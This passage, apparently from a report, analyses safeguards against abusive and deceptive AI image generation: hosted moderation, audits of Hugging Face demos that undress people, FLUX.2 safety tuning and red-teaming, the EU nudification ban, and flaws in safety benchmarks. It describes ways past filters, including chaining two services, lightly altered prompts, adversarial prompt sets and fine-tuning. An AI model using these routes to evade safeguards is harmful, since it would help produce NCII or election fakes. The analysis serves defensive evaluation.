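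A hosted provider also knows which account sent a request. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes a graduated response that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 for people who look for abusive material in ChatGPT. OpenAI warns the user of the consequences and points them to help, removes the conversation, and pauses their access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account or a report to the authorities. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme through which companies alert one another to signals of child sexual exploitation.

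According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, Google evaluates and red-teams its image models before release and uses the results to improve them. It also filters images on its own servers, and developers who use the models through those servers can't remove the filter, even when they think it is wrong.

Hosted safeguards can change quickly. OpenAI released Images 2.0 in April 2026, Images 2.5 in September, and Images 2.6 in November, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a card for Images 2.6. The September card compares Images 2.0 and 2.5 on the same adversarial prompts. The table shows how often a prompt led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen, for Images 2.0 and the larger Images 2.5 model.

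| Category | Images 2.0 | Images 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 2.07% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% |

Most of the rates fell, but none of the differences is statistically significant. The extremism figures, for instance, are consistent with a test of 39 prompts in which the older system let one forbidden picture through. The table is therefore weak evidence that the newer system is safer. Still, OpenAI could test the whole system its users would use. Nobody can do that for an open-weight model, because every operator combines it with different checks or with none.

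### Election pictures on hosted services

A provider that controls its servers may still moderate poorly. In spring 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, asked six image generators for fake election material. All six produced some, including realistic pictures of ballots and a supposed government memo, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

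The centre repeated the test in October, shortly before the American midterm elections. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, explains that ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the spring but now consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons.

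Two services got worse. Meta AI made a picture of a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Google's Gemini produced more realistic pictures than before and no longer put a visible watermark on them, though an invisible one remained.

The spring test also found different safeguards within one product. A slower version of ChatGPT made a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and refused to remove the label. The faster version removed it on request. OpenAI had fixed this by October, when the faster version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused the request entirely.

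In another failure, Runway drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary post, which removed the suggestion of fraud. When the testers uploaded that picture to Gemini, it put the ballots back. Runway had returned a harmless picture, and Google received an edit request with no record of what the user had originally wanted. A provider's logs cover only its own service, so even hosted moderation has gaps when people combine tools.

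Ahmed's account gives examples rather than failure rates, so it can't show how often an ordinary user would get a fake from each service. The improvement at OpenAI may also have been narrow. NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, tested OpenAI's new generator in the same month and reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) that it illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. The Brennan Center's prompts mostly concerned ballots and election procedures, so a fix aimed at those could have left pictures of candidates unaffected.

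The 80% is far higher than the 0.35% in OpenAI's table, probably because the two tests count different things. OpenAI counts pictures that break its own policy, while NewsGuard counts pictures that convey a false claim, whether or not the policy forbids them. A provider can have a very low failure rate by its own rules if those rules permit much of what an outside tester considers harmful. When the Brennan Center tested Grok, the chatbot replied that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. Chatbots are often wrong about their own rules, but if Grok was right, its filters had no rule against election disinformation to enforce.

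According to CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts*, researchers whose work the BBC reported got violent and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT by slightly altering harmless prompts, even after OpenAI had added safeguards in response to disclosures in January 2026.

### What a download leaves behind

These failures happened on services whose owners could still fix them. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't make them run a check and can't take the model back. Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models, acknowledges this about its own releases in *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026). People have downloaded its founding team's open-weight models over 400 million times. A developer can remove the original files from a website, but copies remain on other sites and on private computers.

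The developer also can no longer see how people misuse the model. Suppose 1,000 people each use the same new wording once to get an abusive picture. On a hosted service, those requests end up in one set of logs, where a monitoring team might notice the pattern and add the wording to its training data. If the same people run the model at home, each computer holds a single request and nobody sees a pattern. The operator of a public website that runs an open-weight model can monitor its own users but not those of other sites.

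A person running a model on a private computer has no account to suspend. Someone who has lost access to a hosted service can switch to a downloaded model and make as many attempts as the hardware allows without anyone noticing.

Open weights help researchers build detectors by letting them read the generator's internal values and test it without its outer safeguards. With a hosted service, outsiders can test only the complete system, which its owner may change during the test.

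### Missing checks on Hugging Face

Many people who use open-weight models never download them. Hugging Face offers demos called Spaces that run in a web browser. Developers write the code for a Space, but anyone can use a public one, often for free. By July 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million Spaces.

For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin of AI Forensics collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories of generative task on 25 June 2026. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to look for moderation in the source code of every Space that produced images or video. Only 3% of these Spaces checked their output, and none checked the prompts or pictures that users submitted. Most of the few that checked output used the old Stable Diffusion safety checker, which covers only sexual content.

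The researchers then gave the nine models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces the same AI-generated picture of a person and asked each model to undress the person. Seven complied. The researchers did not disguise the request, so these seven had either no safeguard against it or a very weak one.

The third experiment used the demos that logged requests without making pictures. Of the 1,081 distinct requests, 73% (about 790) were sexual. Of those, 83% were to undress or sexualise someone in the uploaded picture, and 95% of these people were women. About 53 requests (6.7% of the sexual ones) targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable people such as celebrities.

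All three results have limits. The code audit relied on a language model's reading and could have missed a check that ran outside the Space's own code, such as one run by an outside service the Space called. It also left out private Spaces and those that require permission to use. The second test used one request and one picture per model, and the nine popular models weren't a random sample.

The traffic figures depend on who happened to visit. Another language model, Gemma 4, classified the requests. The researchers checked some of its answers by hand but give no error rate. They also couldn't tell how many of the people in the uploaded pictures were real, so the share of requests for NCII is uncertain even if every request was classified correctly.

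Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their demos for sexual use. That is plausible for Spaces that do advertise it, but the figure could be too high for image editing in general, because people whose requests ChatGPT refuses have to look elsewhere, while someone removing a background can use almost any service. The demos also answered every request with an error message, which may have led some people to reword their requests and try again. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but a reworded request would have counted as a new one.

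Even if the true share were a third of the measured one, these demos would need far more moderation than the audit found. Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. Bouchaud and Semenzin told the company about their findings before publication and used some of its feedback, but neither their report nor Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* quotes a statement from the company.

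The study is sometimes hard to separate from the wider worry about downloads, but it concerns Spaces, which are demos that Hugging Face hosts on its own infrastructure. The company could therefore in principle check their inputs and outputs, which it could not do for a model running on a private laptop. In June, neither Hugging Face nor the Spaces' creators had decided to run those checks.

### Hosted moderation for a self-run model

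An operator who runs an open-weight model can still send each prompt and image to another company's moderation service. This restores some of the benefits of hosted moderation that are lost when a model is downloaded. The company can update the classifier for all its customers at once, and if many websites use the service, the company may notice abuse that no single site would recognise.

Hosted moderation also means giving another company the users' requests. For an editing service, these include photographs of people who may not know their picture was uploaded. Operators often run a model themselves to keep such material private. A local guard can check the same requests without sending them to another company.

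However, a local guard needs its own memory. SafeVision-8B has about 8 billion parameters, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. That would fill the kind of graphics card that Z-Image-Turbo fits on, leaving no room for the generator. An operator would need a second card, or a compressed or smaller guard. hfmlsoc's prompt filter, with 270 million parameters, would need only about half a gigabyte, but it covers only one type of request, in English.

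A hosted moderation service needs almost no computing power from the operator, but every check requires a network request, and any fee rises with traffic. The operator also has to decide what happens when the service doesn't respond. Refusing every request would stop the site from working during an outage, while allowing every request would let anyone who noticed the outage get harmful prompts through.

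The supplier's policy may not fit the site. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who make advertising pictures complain that Google's image filter blocks ordinary swimwear photography, and one reports that it blocked a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. These are individual complaints about filters on Google's own model, but a site for fashion photographers that bought moderation from a general supplier could have the same problem. A general service may also not check for everything the site forbids, such as company logos. The operator can edit the policy of a local guard model, although most of the guard models in Song and colleagues' test followed such edits poorly.

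A hosted classifier is more secure in one respect, because its operator can limit and record attempts to get past it. If a guard model's weights are published, anyone can privately test altered pictures against a copy until one passes.

Most operators can't lawfully train or test their own CSAM classifier, so they have little choice but to use someone else's. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a free hosted classifier in November 2026 that looks for previously unseen material. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI built it with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It gives a separate signal of whether a picture may be AI-generated, which OpenAI says no other widely available classifier does.

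OpenAI estimated that, on pictures uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, so precision would rise from 10% to 19%. Three early partners also reported results. At fal, which runs generative models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM, which is a measure of precision. At invideo AI, a video-generation service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, though that rate also depends on the company's own rules. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The reported results do not include recall for realistic generated pictures, which matters most for a text-to-image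 service.

Operators have to apply for access. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation must be able to review flagged pictures and report them to the national center. ROOST's free software, Coop, supports both, so a small website could qualify without buying anything, but somebody there would have to look at the flagged pictures. A person generating pictures alone at home would have no reason to apply.

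A local guard and a hosted moderation service both work only if the operator wants them, and the operator can usually switch off either one by changing a few lines of code. They suit a business that wants to keep abusive pictures off its site, but they don't stop an operator who wants to make such pictures or profits from people who do.

### What can travel with the weights

A developer who can't control the operator can try to change the model before releasing it. Black Forest Labs has published the most detailed recent account of such an attempt, for its FLUX.2 models.

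The first measure was to filter the training data. Black Forest Labs removed several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, and worked with the Internet Watch Foundation to remove known CSAM. A model trained on few nude pictures should be less able to generate them, and it has less lawful material to combine into an unlawful picture. ART's results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed that this protection is incomplete.

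The model then went through several rounds of safety tuning, which is further training meant to suppress particular concepts. The tuning covered both text prompts and edits of uploaded photographs, because a model that does not generate a nude person from a description can still undress someone in a photograph. Academic methods for removing concepts from a trained model have a similar aim.

Black Forest Labs hired a company called Cinder to attack its five open-weight models before release. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, including plain requests, disguised ones and instructions to combine or alter photographs. People then judged whether each result was potential NCII or CSAM. They counted a picture as NCII if, among other things, the person was undressed and still identifiable, so a tuned model could pass by changing the face, cropping the picture or ignoring the instruction.

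Safety tuning reduced successful attacks by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The released models had less than a tenth as many failures as other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

This is encouraging, but the comparison favours FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs used Cinder's results on unfinished versions to adjust its tuning, while the other companies' models were tested only once they were complete. The published rates are also relative to that of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A tenth of that model's failure rate would be 6%, or about 230 prompts, if it had failed on 60% of them, but 1%, or 38 prompts, if it had failed on 10%.

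InGuard's tests suggest that the protection is specific to the harms Black Forest Labs worked on. The test prompts asked for pornography, gore and copyrighted characters, and most involved no real person. Without a guardrail, one of the FLUX.2 models produced a disallowed picture for 43% of these prompts, compared with 49% to 56% for the four other generators, which is far less than a tenfold difference.

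The largest uncertainty is whether the protection survives further training. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune them, and a small LoRA adapter is cheap to train and easy to share. Black Forest Labs didn't measure this directly, but it expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power an attacker would need. That seems reasonable for data filtering, because the attacker would have to teach the model something it had barely seen. Safety tuning may be easier to undo if it hides knowledge that is still in the weights. A researcher could test this lawfully by training FLUX.2 on growing numbers of explicit pictures of consenting adults and recording when the protection fails.

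Protecting one model also helps less when people can use unprotected alternatives. Because seven of nine leading editing models comply with a plain harmful request, someone whose request FLUX.2 refuses can switch to another model instead of retraining FLUX.2. Safety tuning would make more difference if most developers did it, but older models would still be in circulation.

Black Forest Labs also supplies filters with its open-weight models. The licences for its most capable open-weight models forbid unlawful use and require operators to run filters. According to the company, standard moderation removed nearly all the remaining failures in later tests with Cinder, but that result applies only to operators who run the filter. A filter that is on by default still protects against carelessness, since a developer who copies the example code gets the check automatically.

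A licence gives Black Forest Labs grounds to demand that a website stop misusing a model, and the company says it sends such demands and follows them up. It has no comparable way to discover what someone does with a model at home. The two smallest FLUX.2 models, with 4 billion parameters each, are released under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that doesn't require filters. They are also among the easiest to run on an ordinary computer, so preventing harmful output depends almost entirely on how they were trained. Black Forest Labs reports that its small models had the fewest failures, which makes the choice of licence easier to defend.

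### What a hosting site can do

Model-sharing sites are among the few places where many users of open weights still go through a single company. These sites can remove adapters made to undress people, and Black Forest Labs says that Hugging Face and CivitAI keep improving at this. The sites can also remove written guides, such as the posts Bouchaud and Semenzin found on Hugging Face that ranked undressing services by price and by how well they preserved the victim's face.

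Searching tags and descriptions would find tools that openly advertise such uses, but would miss a general editing demo that can also be used this way. AI Forensics therefore built a prototype that tests what a Space can do, using the face-matching check that Bouchaud and Faddoul proposed. In an update of 5 August 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin report that the prototype automatically found Spaces capable of producing NCII. They regard this as proof that the approach is feasible, but the update gives no error rates.

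If seven of the nine leading editing models can undress someone, removing every model that can would also remove most of the popular tools for restoring old photographs or changing a background. It would be better for Hugging Face to keep these models but require any public demo of them to check its output. The site could provide a standard check by default, with exemptions on request, and retest a demo whenever its author changes the code. Demos that accept no photographs of other people could still allow adult content made with consent, although a text prompt could name a celebrity.

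Checks on public demos would stop people who depend on those demos. There may be many such people, since undressing someone through a Space takes no technical skill. Others could download the same model from the same site and run it without the check. Limiting downloads too would affect many more legitimate users, and people could still use existing copies.

### The EU ban on nudification systems

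European lawmakers have moved to make some of these choices mandatory. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a ban on nudification systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's AI Act. The ban was due to take effect on 2 December 2026, but when AI Forensics published its study in July, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, still had to formally adopt the package before it could enter into force.

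According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban covers systems designed to create sexually explicit or intimate pictures of people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against producing them. The ban also applies to AI-generated CSAM, and it is aimed at users who make such pictures of real people as well as at companies.

A website that advertises undressing clearly belongs to the first kind. For general editing models, the question is what counts as a reasonable safeguard, and the answer could determine how much the ban achieves for open weights. If a bundled filter is enough, a developer could comply by shipping a program that any user can delete. If the safeguard has to be in the weights, developers would need something like Black Forest Labs' tuning and evidence of how well it withstands retraining, which nobody has yet published for FLUX.2. A regulator could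 also look at the operators of public demos, starting with the 97% of audited Spaces that have no output check.

Bouchaud and Semenzin warn that the wording may not cover every kind of harm. For example, a picture of a clothed person in a sexualised pose might not count as explicit or intimate.

An earlier EU law, Directive 2024/1385 on violence against women, already requires member states to criminalize producing or altering sexually explicit material of this kind and then making it available to the public, so it applies when someone shares a picture. The new ban would also cover making the picture, but a person who runs a downloaded model at home and shows nobody the result leaves no log for a provider, a hosting site or a regulator to find.

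## What public benchmarks measure and leave out

People usually test whether a safeguard works, or works better than a competitor's, on a public benchmark. For text-to-image systems, the benchmark is typically a fixed list of prompts, each labelled with the kind of harm it is expected to produce. The tester runs the prompts through a generator, and an automatic judge decides which pictures are forbidden. The hit rate is the share of prompts or pictures that the judge counts as forbidden. The tester then turns the safeguard on and measures how far the hit rate falls.

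### Where the prompts come from

Several detectors in earlier sections were trained or tested on I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts). To build it, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, chose 26 keywords and phrases for seven kinds of content, including hate, self-harm and illegal activity. For each keyword or phrase, they searched Lexica, the gallery that Qu and colleagues later used for UnsafeBench, and collected the prompts for the top 250 images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

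Lexica's search compares the keyword with pictures, not with the wording of prompts, so a harmless prompt could enter I2P if it had once produced a picture that matched the keyword. A toxicity classifier rated only 1.5% of I2P's prompts as toxic.

When the researchers generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4, Q16 or NudeNet flagged 39% of them. Some of those flags were false alarms. The strongest setting of the team's own safety method reduced the figure to 9%, and the team believed that most of the pictures still flagged were harmless, so it took 9% as the judge's approximate false-positive rate. If the judge missed nothing, the true share p of inappropriate pictures satisfies

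0.39 = p + 0.09(1 − p)

which gives about 33%.

A picture from a prompt labelled risky may be judged harmless because the label is wrong, the random starting noise happened to produce a harmless image, or the generator failed to follow the prompt. The developers may also have suppressed that kind of content, or the judge may have missed it. The hit rate doesn't separate these causes. I2P marks the prompts that mostly produced inappropriate pictures, so a tester can use only those, but the marks are based on Stable Diffusion's output and may not hold for other generators.

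Unsafe Diffusion also takes its prompts from Lexica users. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) starts with larger public collections of user prompts, removes near-duplicates and has language models vote on each prompt's category. It collects about 70,000 prompts but tests generators on only 2,669: 1,787 about toxic content, 646 about privacy and intellectual property, and 236 neutral prompts about people, which test for demographic bias. Six-CD combines curated prompts with templates and, according to *InGuard*, keeps a prompt only if at least four of five generated pictures are unsafe.

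| Benchmark | Source | Prompts | Labels | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | Lexica users | 4,703 | 7 categories | 32.0% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | Lexica users | 434 | 5 categories | 45.5% |
| T2ISafety | Public collections of user prompts | About 70,000 | 44 categories in 12 groups | 51.2% |
| Six-CD | Curated prompts and templates | – | – | – |
| T2I-RiskyPrompt | Earlier benchmarks and GPT-4o | 6,432 | 14 categories, plus a reason | 74.1% |

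The hit rates come from a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which does not include Six-CD. They used only prompts for sexual, violent, disturbing and illegal content, 3,270 from I2P and 424 from T2ISafety, and generated one picture per prompt on each of eight open generators. LAION's NSFW_Detector classified the sexual pictures and Q16 classified the rest, so the rates include the errors of both.

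### How T2I-RiskyPrompt was made

Zhang and colleagues built T2I-RiskyPrompt in six stages:

1. They collected 12,251 prompts. Most of the sexual, violent and disturbing ones came from I2P and two benchmarks for video generators. GPT-4o wrote prompts from pictures of 203 Disney and Pokémon characters and the logos of 200 companies. It also combined visual elements associated with crime into prompts about illegal activities.
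2. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to make them clearer and emphasise their category. It refused to rewrite the sexual ones, so the team trained a Llama 3 model to do it.
3. Software removed any prompt whose CLIP similarity to another was above 0.8.
4. GPT-4o assigned categories and people checked them. About one prompt in six has more than one category.
5. The team generated four pictures per prompt, two with Stable Diffusion 3 and two with FLUX.1. People discarded the prompts whose pictures lacked the intended content.
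6. People examined the remaining risky pictures and wrote down which visible elements made them risky.

This process kept just over half of the prompts and produced 20,792 labelled pictures.

Most of the lead over I2P in hit rate remains on generators that were not used to select the prompts. The fifth stage used Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 to help select them, and both were also among the eight generators in the comparison. The average hit rate was 77.2% on those two and 73.0% on the other six.

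The rewriting matters more for anyone testing a prompt filter, because a prompt that emphasises its own category is easier for a text filter to catch. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, is 86 for T2I-RiskyPrompt and between 2,500 and 2,620 for I2P, Unsafe Diffusion and T2ISafety. Zhang and colleagues count the low perplexity as an advantage because the intention of each prompt is clearer. But the other three collections come from real users, so their high perplexity partly reflects how people write.

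The categories are broad. "Bloody content" includes medical pictures, and "political figures" includes official portraits of presidents. A hit in these categories shows that the generator can draw something on the benchmark's list, but many services would allow such images.

### A judge that knows what to look for

No existing detector covered all 14 categories, so Zhang and colleagues used a vision-language model to judge each picture. The model receives a description of the risky elements that people had noted in their written reasons for that prompt, and answers whether the picture contains them.

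With this help, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 91.8% accuracy. With only general definitions of the categories it averaged 71.0%, while Q16 averaged 47.9%. The largest gain was for illegal trade, from 2.4% to 86.0%. A picture of someone handing over a bag doesn't look illegal, but a model can easily confirm that a bag is changing hands. So for this category, the judge mostly checks whether the generator drew what the prompt described.

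The 91.8% is the judge's accuracy on risky pictures, or its recall. A judge that answered "yes" to everything would score 100%, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate that would show whether their judge flags too many safe pictures. Their main results count a prompt as a hit if the judge flags either of two pictures, which would make false alarms count almost double.

The judge needs a written reason for each prompt, so it can't serve as a filter on a live service, where users' new prompts don't come with one. It may also pass a picture that contains a different harm from the expected one.

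Judges that don't rely on such hints often do badly on unfamiliar pictures. Li and colleagues found that MultiHeaded had an F1 score of 0.942 on pictures from its developers' own dataset, 0.500 on UnsafeBench and 0.175 on a collection of real photographs. ImageGuard, the judge they trained, scored 0.683 on UnsafeBench. A safety result from either judge could therefore change considerably with a new generator, even if that generator is equally safe.

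### Results for generators

The next table shows hit rates for one subcategory from each of T2I-RiskyPrompt's six main categories. The average covers all 14 subcategories.

| Generator | Explicit sexual | Blood | Terrifying | Drugs | Logos | Politicians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 97.6% | 67.6% | 85.2% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| PixArt-α | 20.8% | 91.2% | 94.6% | 82.9% | 52.9% | 83.3% | 77.4% |
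| Stable Diffusion XL | 70.7% | 82.3% | 87.4% | 80.7% | 82.2% | 92.0% | 82.0% |
| FLUX.1 | 95.5% | 86.3% | 86.5% | 91.1% | 96.5% | 92.4% | 88.9% |
| CogView4 | 76.0% | 87.8% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 83.4% | 92.7% | 93.5% | 98.7% | 98.2% | 96.5% | 92.3% |
| Janus Pro | 97.4% | 87.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 90.5% | 82.6% | 88.8% |
| HiDream | 78.1% | 94.6% | 89.7% | 99.4% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 90.3% |

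More capable generators usually had higher hit rates, probably because they follow instructions better and can draw details such as lettering in a logo. Stable Diffusion 3 may have had an advantage because it was used to help select the prompts, but HiDream had no such advantage and still reached 90.3%. The exception was explicit content, where several newer generators had lower hit rates than Stable Diffusion 1.4. This suggests that their developers worked mainly on preventing sexual content.

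T2ISafety ranks generators very differently from T2I-RiskyPrompt. Li and colleagues found Stable Diffusion XL the safest of 15 generators on toxic content in T2ISafety, with 82.6% of results safe compared with 56.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. On T2I-RiskyPrompt, Stable Diffusion XL did slightly worse than 1.4. PixArt-α had the second-lowest safety rate on T2ISafety, and Li and colleagues singled out its sexual content, but that was its best category on T2I-RiskyPrompt. The two benchmarks use different prompts, definitions and judges, any of which could explain the disagreement. An operator choosing a generator by its safety score could make opposite choices depending on the benchmark.

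### Results for defences and filters

Zhang and colleagues also tested nine internal defences, which change how Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates pictures. The first three in the table steer generation while it runs, the next three edit selected weights, and the last three retrain the model. Lower hit rates and lower FID are better. FID measures how much pictures for ordinary captions changed when the defence targeted the first four kinds of content. A dash means training failed.

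| Defence | Explicit sexual | Violence | Terrifying | Illegal | Characters | Politicians | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | 82.6% | 91.4% | |
| Negative prompt | 85.9% | 24.5% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 56.7% | 66.2% | 15.8 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 64.6% | 64.4% | 14.9 |
| SAFREE | 87.9% | 23.2% | 47.0% | 34.1% | 54.5% | 67.1% | 17.6 |
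| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 54.5% | 23.9% | 16.6 |
| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | – | – | 23.1 |
| SPEED | 67.0% | 36.4% | 79.9% | 51.1% | 85.4% | 20.1% | 21.8 |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | – | – | 15.8 |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 28.1% | 0.5% | 36.5 |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 15.7% | 5.9% | 12.1 |

MACE has the lowest hit rate in four of the six columns but changes ordinary pictures the most. TRCE changes them the least and is best on explicit content and characters, but lets through 40% of the prompts about illegal activities. MACE also ranked first of four defences on T2ISafety, so the two benchmarks' rankings agree more closely for defences than for generators.

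A defence's apparent success can depend heavily on the benchmark, as the results for Safe Latent Diffusion show. On I2P, Schramowski and colleagues reported that their "strong" setting cut the share of inappropriate pictures for sexual prompts from 35% to 9%, a reduction of about three-quarters. On T2I-RiskyPrompt's explicit prompts, the hit rate fell only from 97.6% to 87.4%. Part of this difference arises because T2I-RiskyPrompt counts a hit if either of two pictures is forbidden. If the two pictures are independent, the share of forbidden pictures fell from about 85% to 65%, still a reduction of only about a quarter. The settings may also have differed, but content that a prompt only hints at is probably easier to suppress than content that it describes in detail.

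The last group of results is for filters placed around Stable Diffusion 1.4. The earlier section on prompt filters gave some of the figures for the keyword list and NSFW-T.

| Filter | Explicit sexual | Blood | Terrifying | Drugs | Logos | Politicians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 67.6% | 85.2% | 74.1% | 73.7% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| Keyword list | 2.1% | 11.6% | 22.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
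| NSFW-T | 1.3% | 26.1% | 27.6% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| NSFW_Detector | 17.2% | 67.0% | 83.7% | 72.6% | 73.7% | 91.2% | 66.2% |
| Q16 | 83.4% | 18.0% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 72.0% | 75.7% | 51.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 11.2% | 18.2% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 17.7% | 8.9% |

Zhang and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that harm is generally easier to recognise in a prompt than in a picture. The keyword list came from the same prompts, and rewriting had made those prompts more explicit about their category. Neither image filter was built for all 14 subcategories. In Adversarial Nibbler, where people looked for innocently worded prompts, text classifiers missed far more than image classifiers did.

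T2I-RiskyPrompt also can't show how many acceptable requests the four combined filters would block to achieve their 8.9%.

### When old prompts stop working

A benchmark can also become less useful as generators change. *InGuard* measured this by running sexual prompts from six collections on five recent generators. MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell contain adversarial prompts that their developers tuned on early versions of Stable Diffusion or similar models. RevGen is the paper's own benchmark. The table shows how often a prompt produced a picture that the judge, Qwen3.7-Plus, labelled pornographic.

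| Generator | MMA-Diffusion | I2P | T2ISafety | Six-CD | Ring-A-Bell | RevGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image-Turbo | 11.17% | 16.49% | 15.96% | 46.28% | 50.00% | 64.08% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 2.66% | 4.26% | 12.77% | 26.06% | 44.83% | 51.71% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | 25.53% | 12.77% | 19.15% | 55.32% | 60.34% | 76.92% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 1.24% | 3.21% | 2.96% | 11.17% | 52.78% | 30.50% |
| InternVL-U | 4.73% | 4.26% | 8.86% | 17.02% | 44.83% | 47.08% |

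The method behind MMA-Diffusion works much better on an older generator. When Zhang and colleagues used it to disguise 50 explicit prompts, 90% got past their keyword list and produced a forbidden picture on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two tests used different judges and prompts, but the gap between 90% and 1.24% is probably too large for those differences alone to explain.

One possible cause is that newer generators have different text encoders, so a string tuned to an old encoder loses its effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage both use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, yet MMA-Diffusion's hit rate was almost ten times as high on HunyuanImage as on Qwen-Image. The generators also differ in how readily they generate sexual content. FLUX.2-klein, whose developer tuned it against such content, had the lowest rate for every collection except Ring-A-Bell.

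The low rates can make a filter look better than it is. Without any filter, 98.8% of MMA-Diffusion's prompts produce no pornographic picture on FLUX.2-klein, compared with 74.5% on HunyuanImage. A filter that stopped four-fifths of the pornographic pictures on each model would raise these figures to 99.8% and 94.9%. The filter is equally good on both, but a reader who saw only the final figures would think it much better on FLUX.2-klein.

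Old prompts can also mislead when a tester counts how many prompts a filter flags. A filter that refused all of MMA-Diffusion's prompts would have a recall of 100%, yet about 99 of every 100 prompts it refused would not have produced pornographic images on FLUX.2-klein. The remedy in both cases is to publish the share of prompts that work without the filter and measure recall only on those prompts. But only about 12 of every 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts would work on FLUX.2-klein, so in a set of that size each miss would change recall by about eight percentage points.

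Ring-A-Bell's prompts were tuned on early Stable Diffusion models, but at least 44.8% of them worked on each new generator, so age alone doesn't make prompts ineffective. They do produce a narrow range of pictures, however. The Vendi score, which estimates the number of distinct kinds of picture in a set, is 12 to 16 for Ring-A-Bell and 45 to 80 for RevGen. A filter could therefore do well on Ring-A-Bell by recognising a few patterns.

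The samples also seem to be small. For the first three generators in the table, all the percentages for MMA-Diffusion, I2P, T2ISafety and Six-CD are consistent with samples of 188 prompts, and those for Ring-A-Bell with 58. With 188 prompts, MMA-Diffusion's 25.53% on HunyuanImage would be 48 pictures, with a 95% interval from 20% to 32%. Judge error is probably a smaller problem. The team checked about 1,000 labels by hand and found over 98% correct. The judge also labelled at most 0.53% of pictures from RevGen's non-pornographic prompts as pornographic.

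### Gaps in coverage

Most of these benchmarks lack harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones. I2P and T2I-RiskyPrompt have no harmless test prompts. Six-CD's are ordinary captions and risky prompts with the forbidden concept deleted, and T2ISafety's neutral prompts are about demographic bias. RevGen deliberately includes prompts close to the boundary, such as lookalikes of forbidden characters, and at least 30% of its 10,000 prompts carry no risk label. OVERT, discussed in the section on thresholds, also has harmless prompts that look harmful.

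Public benchmarks only partly represent real traffic. I2P, Unsafe Diffusion and T2ISafety contain prompts that people wrote, which is an advantage over rewritten or generated ones. But the prompts taken from Lexica came from Stable Diffusion's public chat server, where people may have asked for different things than they would in private. None of the benchmarks keeps harmful and harmless requests in the proportions that a service receives, so their results can't be used to calculate a detector's precision on that service.

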